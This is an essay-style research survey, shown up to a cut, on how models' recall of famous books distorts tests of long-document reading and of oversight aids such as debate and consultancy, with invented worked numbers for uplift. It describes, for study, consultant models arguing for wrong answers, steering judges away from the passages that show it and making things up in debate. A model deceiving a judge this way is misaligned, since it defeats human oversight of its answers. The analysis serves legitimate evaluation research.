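# Testing long-document reasoning and oversight aids on texts the model already knows

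## Long documents, oversight aids and texts a model already knows

Researchers usually test how well a language model handles a long document by giving it one and asking questions about it. They test tools that help people check an AI system's work in much the same way. The material is a novel, a short story or a long article, and someone has to decide whether an answer about it is right. Well-known books are convenient for both kinds of test because they are long, often free and full of things to ask about. But a model may have learned them in training, and then it can answer by recall, using what it learned instead of the document in front of it.

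OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (September 2021) describes how the company adapted GPT-3, its large language model at the time, to summarize entire books. OpenAI published sample summaries on its website, and a footnote disclosed that the sample books were in the public domain and part of GPT-3's training data. Readers therefore can't tell how much of a sample summary came from the book's text and how much from training. The main evaluation, reported in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), avoided this problem by using the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the review site Goodreads, all too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book and graded the summaries.

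### Two sources for one answer

A language model is a program that predicts text. During training, it goes through a huge collection of web pages, books and other writing, guessing each next token, which is a word or part of one. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, so that the same guesses would be slightly better. The parameters come to hold facts because facts help with prediction. For example, a sentence about Elizabeth Bennet's wedding is easier to finish if the parameters hold the name of the man she marries. Anthropic's *parametric memory and context*, a teaching page from the developer of the Claude models, treats such knowledge as a side effect of this training. The parameters can't hold anything written after the training cutoff, the date when the collection ends.

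The document in a test reaches the model by another route, the context window. The window holds all the text the model can refer to while it writes: the instructions, the question, the document and the reply so far. Anthropic's *context windows* compares it to working memory. The GPT-3 models that Wu and colleagues used had room for 2,048 tokens, perhaps 1,500 words, so a novel of 100,000 words was more than sixty times the limit. Windows have since grown. EconoTimes (November 2026) reported one of a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, which is more than enough to hold *The Count of Monte Cristo*.

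A model can therefore answer a question about a novel correctly from the text in its context window, from its parameters or from both, and the answer looks the same in each case. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these sources. They asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 for detailed plot summaries of 25 classics under two conditions. In the first, the models got only the title and author. In the second, they got the full text without the title or author and were told not to use any prior knowledge of the book. The same two models then compared the summaries for completeness. On average, they rated the summaries written from the full text as more complete, though for a few books, including *Ulysses*, some comparisons favored the summaries written from memory.

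That instruction may not work, because it cannot remove what the model already knows, and a finished summary does not show whether the model complied. The full-text condition therefore measures performance with the text plus whatever the model remembered. A no-document control, which gives the model the question without the document, is cruder but easier to interpret. In *MGAL* (2026), a test of long-document reading, twelve models averaged 0.73 accuracy on one task with the documents and 0.31 without them.

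Familiarity with a subject can also help a model that is using the document. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and figures in Wikipedia extracts with invented ones and kept the structure of the questions the same. All nine models reasoned less accurately about the invented versions, but their wrong answers were seldom the ones that had been correct for the originals. Knowing the subject seems to have made the extracts easier to reason about.

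### Supervising work that takes hours to check

Developers train models partly on human verdicts. People compare or grade answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind of answer they approved. This works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when people can't, training will produce models that merely sound truthful. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people, or weaker models, supervise work they could not check unaided. An oversight aid is anything that helps with the checking, such as a summary written by a model or a critique of an answer. The judge is the person or model that must decide which answer is right.

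In experiments on oversight aids, the judge must be unable to settle the question alone, or the aid has nothing to contribute. But the experimenters must know the right answer to score the judge. Long documents meet both conditions rather well. Reading a novel takes many hours, and Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting their data from people who had read each whole book would have cost over fifty times as much per item. Yet anyone who does read the whole book can check an answer against what it says.

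*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) measures this difference between a reader with time and a reader without it. The dataset, which the best-known debate experiments use, has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts of around 5,000 tokens each. Most of the texts are stories, largely science fiction, from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The question writers had to read the whole text first. Some checkers then answered with no time limit, while five others per question had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords and five more seconds to choose an answer. About half of the questions went into the hard set because most of the hurried checkers got them wrong while the unhurried ones got them right. The majority answer of a fresh panel, reading without a limit, matched the official answer 93.5 percent of the time, so the questions are answerable.

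An experimenter can widen the gap further by withholding the text from the judge. Two copies of the same model then become an expert and a novice because only one has the story. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) adopted this design in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* after other designs had failed. They had first had copies of GPT-4 debate exam-style questions before a GPT-4 judge with the same information, and on nearly all of the tests the judge did worse than a model that answered directly. They think a judge with its own knowledge can use that and ignore the debate, whereas a judge without the story has to rely on the debaters.

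The explanation also shows why a known text is a problem when the judge is a model. Fiction was a sensible choice for human judges, because general knowledge will not tell them what happens in an obscure story, but withholding a story from a model that learned it in training has little effect. Michael and colleagues, who used only human judges, thought GPT-4 had probably trained on their stories. They reasoned that this did no harm while GPT-4 was a debater with access to the full text, but that it could become a problem for anyone who used an AI model as the judge.

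Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) raise a separate objection in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They argue that advanced systems will surpass people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, so hiding an article from the judge models only one part of the gap. The objection seems right, and it limits what even a perfectly clean test on an unknown story can establish. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) shares the concern and reports each judge's accuracy on the relevant topics, measured before the debate began. Hidden texts remain attractive because the experimenter controls exactly what the judge lacks, provided the judge doesn't already know the text.

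Three aids recur in this literature. One is debate, in which two debaters argue for opposing answers and a judge decides. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method, based on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. When the material is too large for the judge, the debaters reveal small pieces of it. These pieces must be genuine, so the experiments with stories mark which quotations match the text.

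In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the judge asks questions before deciding. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate and as a worst case of training on human approval, in which nobody contradicts the expert. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer in everyday use is in much the same position as the judge.

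One way to handle a long document is to build its summary from sections. A model summarizes short stretches, then summarizes the summaries, and so on up to the whole book, so that a person can check any one step against a short input. However, this method loses context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks a main character for her hand, and the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. The model used by Wu and colleagues saw only the section and summarized the request as a proposal of marriage.

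### The book and the answer key

"The model has seen the test" can mean two things. Text contamination means that the training data contained the source document, or accounts of it such as summaries and study guides. Answer contamination means that the training data contained the test's own questions and answers. Michel, Epure and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinction in *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, where a model must identify which character speaks each line of dialogue in a novel. They call the two problems book memorization and annotation contamination.

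Late in *Pride and Prejudice*, a character says "'Tis an etiquette I despise," and the narrator adds only "said he." A reader works out from the surrounding conversation that the speaker is Mr. Bennet. A model might instead remember the scene, from the novel or from one of the many discussions of it, which would be text contamination. Answer contamination would come from a separate file that contains the correct answers. Michel and colleagues scored their model against a public collection in which people had labeled the speaker of 37,131 quotations from 28 novels. A model that had learned those labels could name the speaker without following the conversation, and in principle without having learned anything else about the book.

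All 28 novels are from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The labels for 22 of them appeared in July 2022 and those for the other six in June 2023. The training data of Llama 3 8B, the model under test, ends in March 2023, so the model could have learned the text of the last six novels but not their labels. New questions about an old book prevent answer contamination but not text contamination. To prevent both, a tester needs a held-out document, which is one that was kept out of the training data of every model in the test or written after that data ends. Michel and colleagues therefore labeled one more novel, newer than the cutoff.

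What a model has read about a book can matter as much as whether it has read the book. *PRELUDE* (2025), another test of long-document reading, warns that a model may handle widely read books by recalling published analysis, without needing to understand the text. NarrativeQA, an older test built on books and film scripts, is even more vulnerable. Its questions were written from Wikipedia summaries of the works, and Pang and colleagues observe that the works themselves are usually famous and widely discussed. A model that has learned those summaries has learned the text the questions were based on. This is still text contamination, but it is close to having learned the answers.

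A model's memory of a text can distort a test of its reading ability without distorting a test of an oversight aid. A reading score misleads as soon as recall supplies right answers that the model would not have found in the document. The value of an aid, called its uplift, is the judge's accuracy with the aid minus the judge's accuracy without it. Recall may affect one of those scores, both or neither, depending on who remembers the text. If a debater knows a story by heart but the human judge has never heard of it, the debater's recall need not distort the uplift, although the debater's score on a reading test about that story would be very weak evidence of how well it reads.

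## Why models know famous books, and what that does to their scores

Models can recall far more of some books than of others. *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) measured this for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, using 571 works of English-language fiction from 1749 to 2020. Both models are now obsolete, but later studies still use the method, and the pattern has held up in newer models.

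### Filling in a missing name

OpenAI had not disclosed what its models trained on, so Chang and colleagues had to infer it from the models' answers to a fill-in-the-blank task they call a name cloze. For each book, a program found passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one character's name and no other names of any kind. The researchers drew 100 of these passages at random, leaving out any book that had fewer. They replaced the name in each passage with a blank and asked the model to fill it in. Their prompt included a statement that the model had seen the passage in training, two worked examples and a requirement to guess even if unsure. A book's score is the share of its 100 blanks that the model filled correctly.

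In one passage from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, a man and his family go out to plant yams after heavy rain. The passage doesn't give his name, Okonkwo, but GPT-4 supplied it. One of the researchers tried to name the characters from the passages alone and got every one wrong. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, would have scored 0.6 percent. A high score is therefore hard to explain unless the model knows the book.

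GPT-4 scored 98 percent on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76 percent on the first Harry Potter novel and 62 percent on *Pride and Prejudice*. It averaged 24 percent on the 91 novels from before 1923 and almost the same on science fiction and fantasy. It scored far lower on most other modern fiction, averaging 3.3 percent on bestsellers, 2.6 percent on Pulitzer nominees and 2 percent on English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain. ChatGPT did worse than GPT-4 in every category.

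The figure for *Alice* probably overstates how much of the wording GPT-4 had learned. *OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025), a later study of recall in ten languages, points out that names like Alice are the answer to too many of the blanks. A model that only recognizes the book can score well by answering "Alice" each time.

A low score is harder to interpret. When Michel and colleagues gave the name cloze to Llama 3 8B, the model scored zero on 13 of their 28 novels, including *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, on which GPT-4 had scored 42 percent. That book is so famous that Llama 3 had probably learned something about it but couldn't produce a particular name when asked. A zero on this test therefore does not make a book safe to use.

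Famous books also affected the answers about other books. When GPT-4 and ChatGPT guessed wrong, they were significantly more likely to offer a name from the books they knew best than from the books they knew least.

### Copies, quotations and study guides

Chang and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 scored higher on some books because their text appeared more often in its training data. They couldn't inspect that data, so they counted copies on the web instead. They took ten passages of ten words from each book and searched for exact matches on Google and Bing, and in C4 and the Pile, two public collections of training text. They then used Spearman's correlation to compare the ranking of books by number of matches with the ranking by GPT-4's score. The correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

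For works from before 1928, which were out of copyright in the United States, the correlation ranged from 0.70 with Bing to 0.84 with the Pile. For later works, it was 0.21 with the Pile and 0.41 with Bing. Strings from *Alice* returned an average of 2,590 Google results, compared with 279 for strings from *Anne of Green Gables*.

Copyright does not keep a book's text off the web. Strings from the first Harry Potter novel averaged 3,074 results, more than those from *Alice*. The Internet Archive supplied the most matches for copyrighted books, and Goodreads, where users post favorite quotations, was third. Next came the study sites Course Hero and Quizlet, followed by LitCharts, whose guides summarize and quote from a book chapter by chapter. When teachers assign a novel, much of its text ends up online in pieces, often next to an explanation of what happens.

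Chang and colleagues think that a book's popularity explains both its web copies and the model's recall, so the correlation does not prove that one causes the other. Popular books also turn up in library scans, academic articles and pirated collections, any of which may have been in the training data. Whatever the cause, a search for exact strings gives someone choosing a test document a good guide to which classics a model knows. It is a mediocre guide for modern fiction, where the correlation is only 0.21 to 0.41.

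For comparison, the researchers also ran BERT, a much smaller Google model. It scored near zero on almost every book but 13 percent on *Fifty Shades of Grey*. BERT's training data included a collection that supposedly held free books by unpublished authors. The novel was in it, probably because E. L. James had posted the story on a fan fiction site before a publisher bought it.

### Facts about a book and inferences from a passage

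Chang and colleagues then checked whether memorizing a book helps a model with other tasks. They gave the models a random 250-word passage from each book and asked when the work first appeared. GPT-4's answers were off by an average of 0.6 years for the tenth of books with the highest name cloze scores and 14.5 years for the lowest tenth. ChatGPT's average errors were 3.3 and 29.8 years, and it declined to answer more often for books with low scores.

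Scholars date texts of uncertain age from clues in the language, such as a mention of airplanes or the use of "thee". These clues can narrow a passage down to a period, but hardly to within a year, so GPT-4 must usually have recognized the book and recalled its date.

The second task used the same passages but asked how much time passes in them. Human readers, who did not know which group a book belonged to, supplied the reference answers. GPT-4's estimates correlated with theirs at 0.50 for the best-known tenth of books and 0.27 for the least-known tenth, but with so few books in each group, the difference was not statistically significant. The correlations for the top and bottom fifths were nearly the same, at 0.47 and 0.46.

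The two tasks differ in where the answer can come from. A novel has one publication date, which many web pages list, so a model that has identified the book needs nothing more from the passage. But the amount of time that passes in a particular 250 words varies between passages, and almost nobody has ever written it down. Recognizing the book offers at most a hint, such as the general pace of the story, so the model still has to work out the answer from the passage.

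Most questions in tests of long-document reading fall between these extremes. Any study guide to a detective novel will name the murderer, but few will mention what a minor character had in his pockets in chapter 12. The more likely it is that someone has published the answer, the weaker a correct reply is as evidence that the model read the book. A question about the ending of a famous novel is therefore a poor test, even if a person would need two days of reading to answer it.

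### Studies that found little effect

In *On Classification with Large Language Models in Cultural Analytics*, Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested three newer models on ten tasks that researchers use to study literature and culture by computer. Bamman and Chang had both worked on *Speak, Memory*. The team suspected recall when GPT-4o sorted folktales into 70 traditional types with 84 percent accuracy, compared with 62 percent for the best model trained on labeled examples. A web search for the text of at least one tale also brought up its type number.

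Many of the texts in these tasks contained no names, so the team instead removed five especially unpredictable words from each text and counted the text as memorized if the model restored at least four. By this measure, GPT-4o had memorized 12 percent of the folktales, but it classified those no better than the others. The team made 29 such comparisons across the tasks and models. Because a few would look significant by chance, they set a stricter threshold for significance, and none of the comparisons met it. Four would have met the usual threshold, but those correlations were tiny, at most 0.06 in either direction.

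This is fairly good evidence that knowing the exact wording of a short text did little for these tasks, but weaker evidence about recall in general. Some tasks had almost no memorized texts to compare with the rest. In a haiku task, for example, GPT-4o had apparently memorized about one of the 363 poems. Bamman and colleagues also acknowledge that their check covers only the text and would miss a model that had learned which label goes with it. The check would also miss a model that knows the story of Cinderella, and its type, without having memorized any one version.

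The quotation-attribution study is closer to a test of long-document reading, because Llama 3 8B worked through whole chapters to decide who was speaking. On the first 22 novels, it named the right speaker for 91 percent of quotations, 12 points better than BookNLP+, an earlier system designed for this task. Whether memory explains the result depended on how the researchers measured memory.

The first version of *A Realistic Evaluation of LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Epure and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Llama 3 could name the speaker of a line of dialogue given only the line and the name of the character who hears it. Without the surrounding scene, a reader could answer only by remembering the book. Llama 3 was right 18 percent of the time. On novels where it did better on this test, it also tended to be better at identifying speakers with the surrounding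 text, with a correlation of 0.41. Its accuracy with that text averaged 92 percent on the five novels it remembered best and 83 percent on the five it remembered least.

For the published version, Michel and colleagues devised another measure. They gave the model the title, the author and a passage in which they had replaced the speaker's name with one that occurs nowhere in the book. They counted an answer with the original name as memory and an answer with the new name as reasoning from the passage. The memory score barely correlated with attribution accuracy over all quotations (0.09), though the correlation was 0.34 for lines where the narrator names the speaker. The reasoning score correlated with overall accuracy at 0.52. They concluded that memorization is not the main reason for Llama 3's results.

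That conclusion is plausible, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. They come from only 28 novels, and changing the measure removed the main effect. The correlation with the reasoning score is also unsurprising, because identifying the substituted name is itself a quotation-attribution task.

The results on the extra novel, which is newer than the training data, are more convincing. Llama 3 8B still attributed 97.9 percent of the novel's quotations correctly, and the larger 70B model made only three mistakes in 1,442. These models can clearly do the task without recall. It is still uncertain how much recall helps on a known novel, because the new one was evidently easier than the rest. BookNLP+ rose from 79 percent on the older novels to 98.5 percent on this one, slightly ahead of Llama 3 8B, which had led by 12 points on the older novels. But both systems were so close to a perfect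 score that a real difference in skill would have been hard to see.

Both studies fit the contrast between dating a passage and judging how much time passes in it. If the passage contains the answer and the model can find it there, recall adds little. The risk is greatest when the answer is well known but hard to work out from the passage.

### Recall in other languages

A tester might translate a known book to make it unfamiliar to the model. Srivastava and colleagues tested passages from 20 English-language books, half of them still in copyright, in the original English and in published Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese translations. They also made machine translations into six languages for which they found no published translation, including Yoruba and Tahitian. One task was a version of the name cloze with a more balanced choice of names. In the other, the model saw the whole passage and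 had to give the book's title and author. GPT-4o's scores were as follows.

| Passages | Named title and author | Filled in the missing name |
|---|---|---|
| English originals | 92.3% | 38.6% |
| Published translations | 83.4% | 19.7% |
| New machine translations | 69.4% | 6.3% |

GPT-4o could not have trained on the new translations, yet it identified the book more than two-thirds of the time. Models scored close to zero on books from 2024, so lucky guessing does not explain GPT-4o's result.

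Much of the models' accuracy depended on the characters' names. When the researchers masked the name in each passage, average accuracy across all the models fell from 36.5 to 6.7 percent on the new translations and from 63.8 to 33.6 percent on the English originals. Shuffling the words of a passage had a smaller effect, typically lowering accuracy by three to eight points. A few distinctive words are often enough for a model to identify a book, even when the sentences no longer make sense.

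The gap between the two columns also helps explain the zero for *Dorian Gray*. Identifying a book is much easier than supplying a missing word from it, and a model only needs to identify a book to draw on what it has learned about its plot, characters or date. A tester who relies on the name cloze alone will therefore underestimate how many books a model can recognize.

### How much of a book newer models retain

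*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models to see how much of the exact wording of 200 books they had memorized. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so the researchers could calculate how likely a model was to continue a passage word for word. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and counted the next 50 as memorized if the probability of an exact match was at least 0.1 percent.

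That threshold is harder to reach than it sounds. A model that gave each correct token a 90 percent chance would produce all 50 only about 0.5 percent of the time (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). As a control, the researchers ran the same test on novels from 2025, which Llama 3.1 could not have seen. In one of them, every stretch apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations had a probability more than a trillion times below the threshold.

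By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had retained about 96 percent of the first Harry Potter novel, 49 percent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* and 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel, the figure was below 0.4 percent. Most of the 200 books were under 2 percent, although the model had trained on the collection they came from, so being in the training data is not enough for a model to learn a book's wording. The average across the collection is also a poor guide to any single book. The model had retained only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from the whole collection, but virtually all of George Orwell's *1984*.

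Models also seem to learn passages from web pages that quote them. The seven largest models all retained the same two parts of *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations that many websites repeat. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce a few passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were well-known passages that the book quotes from other sources, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

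Models of similar size can differ greatly in how much of the same book they remember. Two of them, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, retained 4 and 6 percent of *The Alchemist*, against Llama's 49 percent. On a stricter threshold of 1 percent, Llama 1 65B retained a quarter of the Harry Potter novel and the slightly larger Llama 3.1 70B retained 91 percent. Testers therefore have to check recall for each model, and again when a developer releases a new version. Larger models also generally remember more. In the English name cloze by Srivastava and colleagues, accuracy rose from 8.5 percent for the smallest Llama 3.1 model to 33.1 percent for the largest. The link is regular enough that *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) tests 56 models on well-known texts to estimate their size.

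Even these figures can understate what a model will remember during a test. When Cooper and colleagues supplied 800 tokens of *Beloved* instead of 50, the share that Llama 3.1 70B retained rose from 12.5 to nearly 80 percent. Such cued recall appears only when something reminds the model of the text. A long-document test gives the model the entire book, a far stronger cue than any short probe.

Commercial models also retain a lot of text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports how much of the first Harry Potter novel four of them reproduced almost word for word: 95.8 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent for Grok 3 and 4 percent for GPT-4.1. According to the news site The Decoder, the tests ran in August and September 2025, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. It may therefore have memorized much more than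 the 4 percent it reproduced.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported in March that commercial models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of some books after further training. This widely discussed claim deserves less weight. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that the calculation counted matches of only five words, when researchers normally require about 37. The models had also received detailed summaries of each passage, so they could have produced some of the matching phrases by expanding the summaries. The study did not repeat the measurement on books too new for the models to have seen, which would have shown how many matches occur without memory. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of hundreds of words, are genuine recall, but the objection to the headline figure seems sound. The study may have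 mistaken text from the prompt for memory, which is the reverse of the usual error in reading tests.

These measurements all concern wording, but most questions about a book require only its plot. *Multilingual in Name Only* (2026) compared stories written by three models with well-known works with the same titles. All three models reproduced the plot of "The Tortoise and the Hare" completely. For classics of Urdu literature, the overlap was effectively zero, which the paper takes as confirmation that those works were absent from the training data. Low overlap doesn't confirm this, because Llama 3.1 barely retained many of the books it had trained on. Still, the result suggests that a story can be a classic to millions of readers and nearly unknown to a model.

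## How recall by each participant changes the measured benefit of an oversight aid

In a full trial of an oversight aid, the judge answers some questions with neither the document nor the aid (accuracy u), some with the aid (accuracy a) and some with the whole document (accuracy d). The uplift from the aid is a − u, and the gap between having the whole document and having neither is d − u. Dividing the uplift by the gap gives the share of the gap closed, which Khan and colleagues call the "performance gap recovered".

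The table uses invented numbers to show how recall can change these results. Each question has two possible answers, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

| Who recalls what | No document or aid | With the aid | With the document | Uplift | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody recalls anything | 50% | 75% | 92.5% | 25 points | 59% |
| The judge recalls 30% of the answers in every condition | 65% | 82.5% | 94.75% | 17.5 points | 59% |
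| The comparison judge recalls 40% of the answers once it has the document | 50% | 75% | 95.5% | 25 points | 55% |
| Quotations, in the aid or in the document, remind the judge of 20% of the answers | 50% | 80% | 94% | 30 points | 68% |

Recall inflates at least one accuracy in each case, so it always threatens the validity of the absolute scores. Its effect on the aid's estimated benefit is harder to predict, because the uplift may fall, rise or stay the same, and the share of the gap closed doesn't always change with it.

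### A judge who knows the text

Suppose the judge recalls a share r of the answers, whichever condition it is in. It gets those questions right and does as well on the others as it would on an unknown text. An accuracy of x then becomes r + (1 − r)x. The uplift becomes

[r + (1 − r)a] − [r + (1 − r)u] = (1 − r)(a − u).

Recall adds r to both scores, so r cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The uplift still shrinks because the aid can't improve an answer that the judge already has right. With r at 0.3, an uplift of 25 points becomes 17.5. The gap between the judges with and without the document shrinks by the same factor, from 42.5 points to 29.75, so the aid still closes 59 percent of it.

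Recall by the judge makes a useful aid look weaker and its effect harder to detect. To detect an uplift of 17.5 points as reliably as one of 25, a tester using separate questions in each condition would need about 1.7 times as many questions. A tester who skips the unaided run and assumes that the judge would have scored 50 percent will instead overstate the benefit, because the aided score of 82.5 percent then looks like an uplift of 32.5 points.

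### An assistant or debater that knows the text

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the judge knows nothing about the documents, but the assistant learned 60 percent of them in training. With the assistant's help, the judge gets 85 percent right on those documents and 65 percent on the others. The overall score is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 65 = 77 percent, an uplift of 27 points over guessing.

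The judge did gain 27 points on this test, but would gain only 15 on new documents. If a judge with the document scores 92.5 percent, these gains close 64 percent of the gap on the test and 35 percent on new documents.

An assistant normally has the document in front of it, so its memory matters only if it supplies something the assistant would have missed while reading. That can happen with long books. Fu and colleagues compared 25 pairs of summaries per book, with one summary in each pair written from memory and the other from the full text. Scores could range from −25, if every text-based summary was more complete, to 25, if every memory-based summary was. *The Count of Monte Cristo*, at almost half a million words, scored above 20 for some combinations of writing and judging model. Fu and colleagues suggest that writing from memory avoids models' known tendency to overlook material in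 the middle of a very long input. An assistant that knows the novel could fill such gaps without anyone noticing. But such books were exceptions, so a 20-point advantage from memory is probably generous for an ordinary book.

Remembering the story could also help a debater find the decisive line. In the study by Khan and colleagues, poor choice of quotations by the debater with the correct answer contributed to 67 percent of human judges' wrong verdicts in debates. Believing the assigned answer may help as well. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs, but that study used subjective questions, and remembering a plot is rather different from holding an opinion.

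A consultant arguing for the wrong answer could also use its memory of the text to steer the judge away from passages that show the answer is wrong. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive experts made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. If remembering the story has the same effect as being more persuasive, a test on known texts will overstate the uplift from debate and understate the uplift from consultancy, making the difference between the two methods look larger than it would be on new documents.

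### A comparison judge who knows the text

The judge with the document is supposed to show how well a judge can do by reading. If it also remembers the text, its score is too high and the aid appears to close less of the gap, even though the aided judge gained just as much.

In the table, this lowers the share only from 59 to 55 percent, because a judge who scores 92.5 percent by reading has little room to improve. The effect is larger when the document is hard to read. Suppose a model gets 80 percent right by reading a very long novel, and recall raises this to 90 percent. If the gap was 30 points without recall, it is now 40, so an uplift of 25 points closes only 62.5 percent of it instead of 83 percent. A tester could wrongly conclude that the aid is much worse than reading the book.

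This can happen even if the same model plays both roles and shows no sign of recall without the document, because the full text can cue its memory.

### An aid that reminds the judge

A judge who can't place a story from the question alone may recognize it once a debater quotes from it. This cued recall raises the aided score but not the unaided one. If quotations lead the judge to recall 20 percent of the answers, the aided score rises from 75 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80 percent. With an unaided score of 50 percent, the uplift then appears to be 30 points, although the aid's arguments and evidence would provide only 25 on a story the judge didn't know.

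Cued recall could have affected the experiments by Khan and colleagues, because judges saw quotations only when they had a debate or a consultant to help them. A GPT-4 judge did better when shown only the quotations from a transcript than when shown only the arguments. Cued recall would produce this result, but a simpler explanation is that the quotations were checked against the story, whereas a debater defending the wrong answer could make things up in its arguments.

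The best evidence that reminders matter comes from tests of factual knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each model was given the article up to the point where the fact appears and asked to supply the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could do this for 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without the article or time to reason, they failed to recall 26 to 34 percent. The scoring exaggerates this difference somewhat, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests with the article, but counted as recalled only if the model passed all four questions without it. Even so, a model may hold facts that it doesn't recall when given only a question.

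In the same study, letting the reasoning models think before answering allowed them to recall 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly. A judge that reasons at length about a debate but answers immediately without one could therefore recall more with the debate, even if the debate contains no quotations.

In the other result, models found it harder to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club than to say where Oasis played theirs. With multiple-choice options, questions like the first were no harder than questions like the second. The options in a typical debate experiment may also remind the judge of the story. Because the options appear in every condition, any such reminder would act like ordinary recall by the judge and tend to shrink the uplift.

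Even a very short cue can be enough to prompt recall. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer to questions the models had got wrong. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. A quotation may help less, because the first token gives away part of the answer. In checks on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token lowered accuracy, so a badly chosen quotation might similarly mislead a judge.

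Some cues have no detectable effect. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) used a model to judge which replies had changed someone's mind on the online forum ChangeMyView. To check whether the model remembered the outcomes, the study told it where the exchanges came from. Its accuracy changed by −0.1 points (95 percent confidence interval −2.4 to +2.3). This is reassuring for obscure forum posts but less so for novels, whose plots appear on many more web pages. The name of a forum is also a much weaker reminder than a passage from the text.

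### Recall that is abandoned, wrong or uneven

The formula for the judge rests on three assumptions, any of which can be false: that recalled answers are correct, that the judge sticks to them, and that recall is equally likely for every kind of question.

An oversight aid can lead a judge to abandon a correct answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Sonnet 4 initially answered about 85 percent of science and technology questions correctly. Its accuracy fell by eight percentage points after consultancies, a statistically significant drop, and by six after debates, which was not significant. GPT-5.2 began at the same level and gained almost six points from debates. Whether a judge keeps its correct answers therefore seems to depend on the model.

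If the judge in the table gives up one in ten of its recalled answers after hearing the aid, the uplift falls from 17.5 to 14.5 points, and the share of the gap closed falls from 59 to 49 percent. If the judge had recalled 80 percent of the answers and still gave up one in ten of them, its score would drop from 90 percent without the aid to 87 percent with it. The aid would appear to do harm, even though it adds 25 points on an unknown text.

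A model's memory of a book can also be false or incomplete. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models*, had six models summarize well-known books from memory, then had the same models grade each summary against a study guide. Most books averaged 6 or 7 out of 10, where a 6 means the summary covers most major plot points but misses key details or characters. The grades don't separate omissions from errors, and several of the models were small, but a judge relying on such memories would sometimes be wrong.

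If the judge remembers something relevant to 30 percent of the questions, but half of those memories point to the wrong answer, its unaided accuracy is 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 50 percent, the same as that of a judge with no knowledge of the book. An unaided score at the level of guessing therefore doesn't rule out recall. If the judge still answers from its false memories when it has the aid, the uplift is 17.5 points, as before. If the aid corrects those memories as often as it leads a judge with no knowledge of the book to the right answer, the uplift is 28.75 points, which is more than on an unknown text.

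Debate may not easily correct a judge's false memory. The same debate study told some model judges to hold false general beliefs about a topic. Among these judges, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13 to 8 percent after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose only from 4 to 20 percent. These figures probably overstate the difficulty, because a false memory may be easier to correct than a belief the model has been instructed to hold.

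The assumption of even recall is the least realistic of the three. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from Wikipedia's most and least visited pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all of both, but without reasoning it recalled 85 percent of the popular facts it had stored and only 63 percent of the obscure ones. This suggests that a judge will recall a novel's main plot more often than its minor details.

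Uneven recall distorts the results if the aid also works better on some questions than on others. Suppose half of the questions concern the plot and half the details, and the judge guesses at both without help. The aid raises accuracy to 90 percent on the plot and 60 percent on the details, which averages to the same 75 percent as before. Now suppose the judge recalls 30 percent of all the answers.

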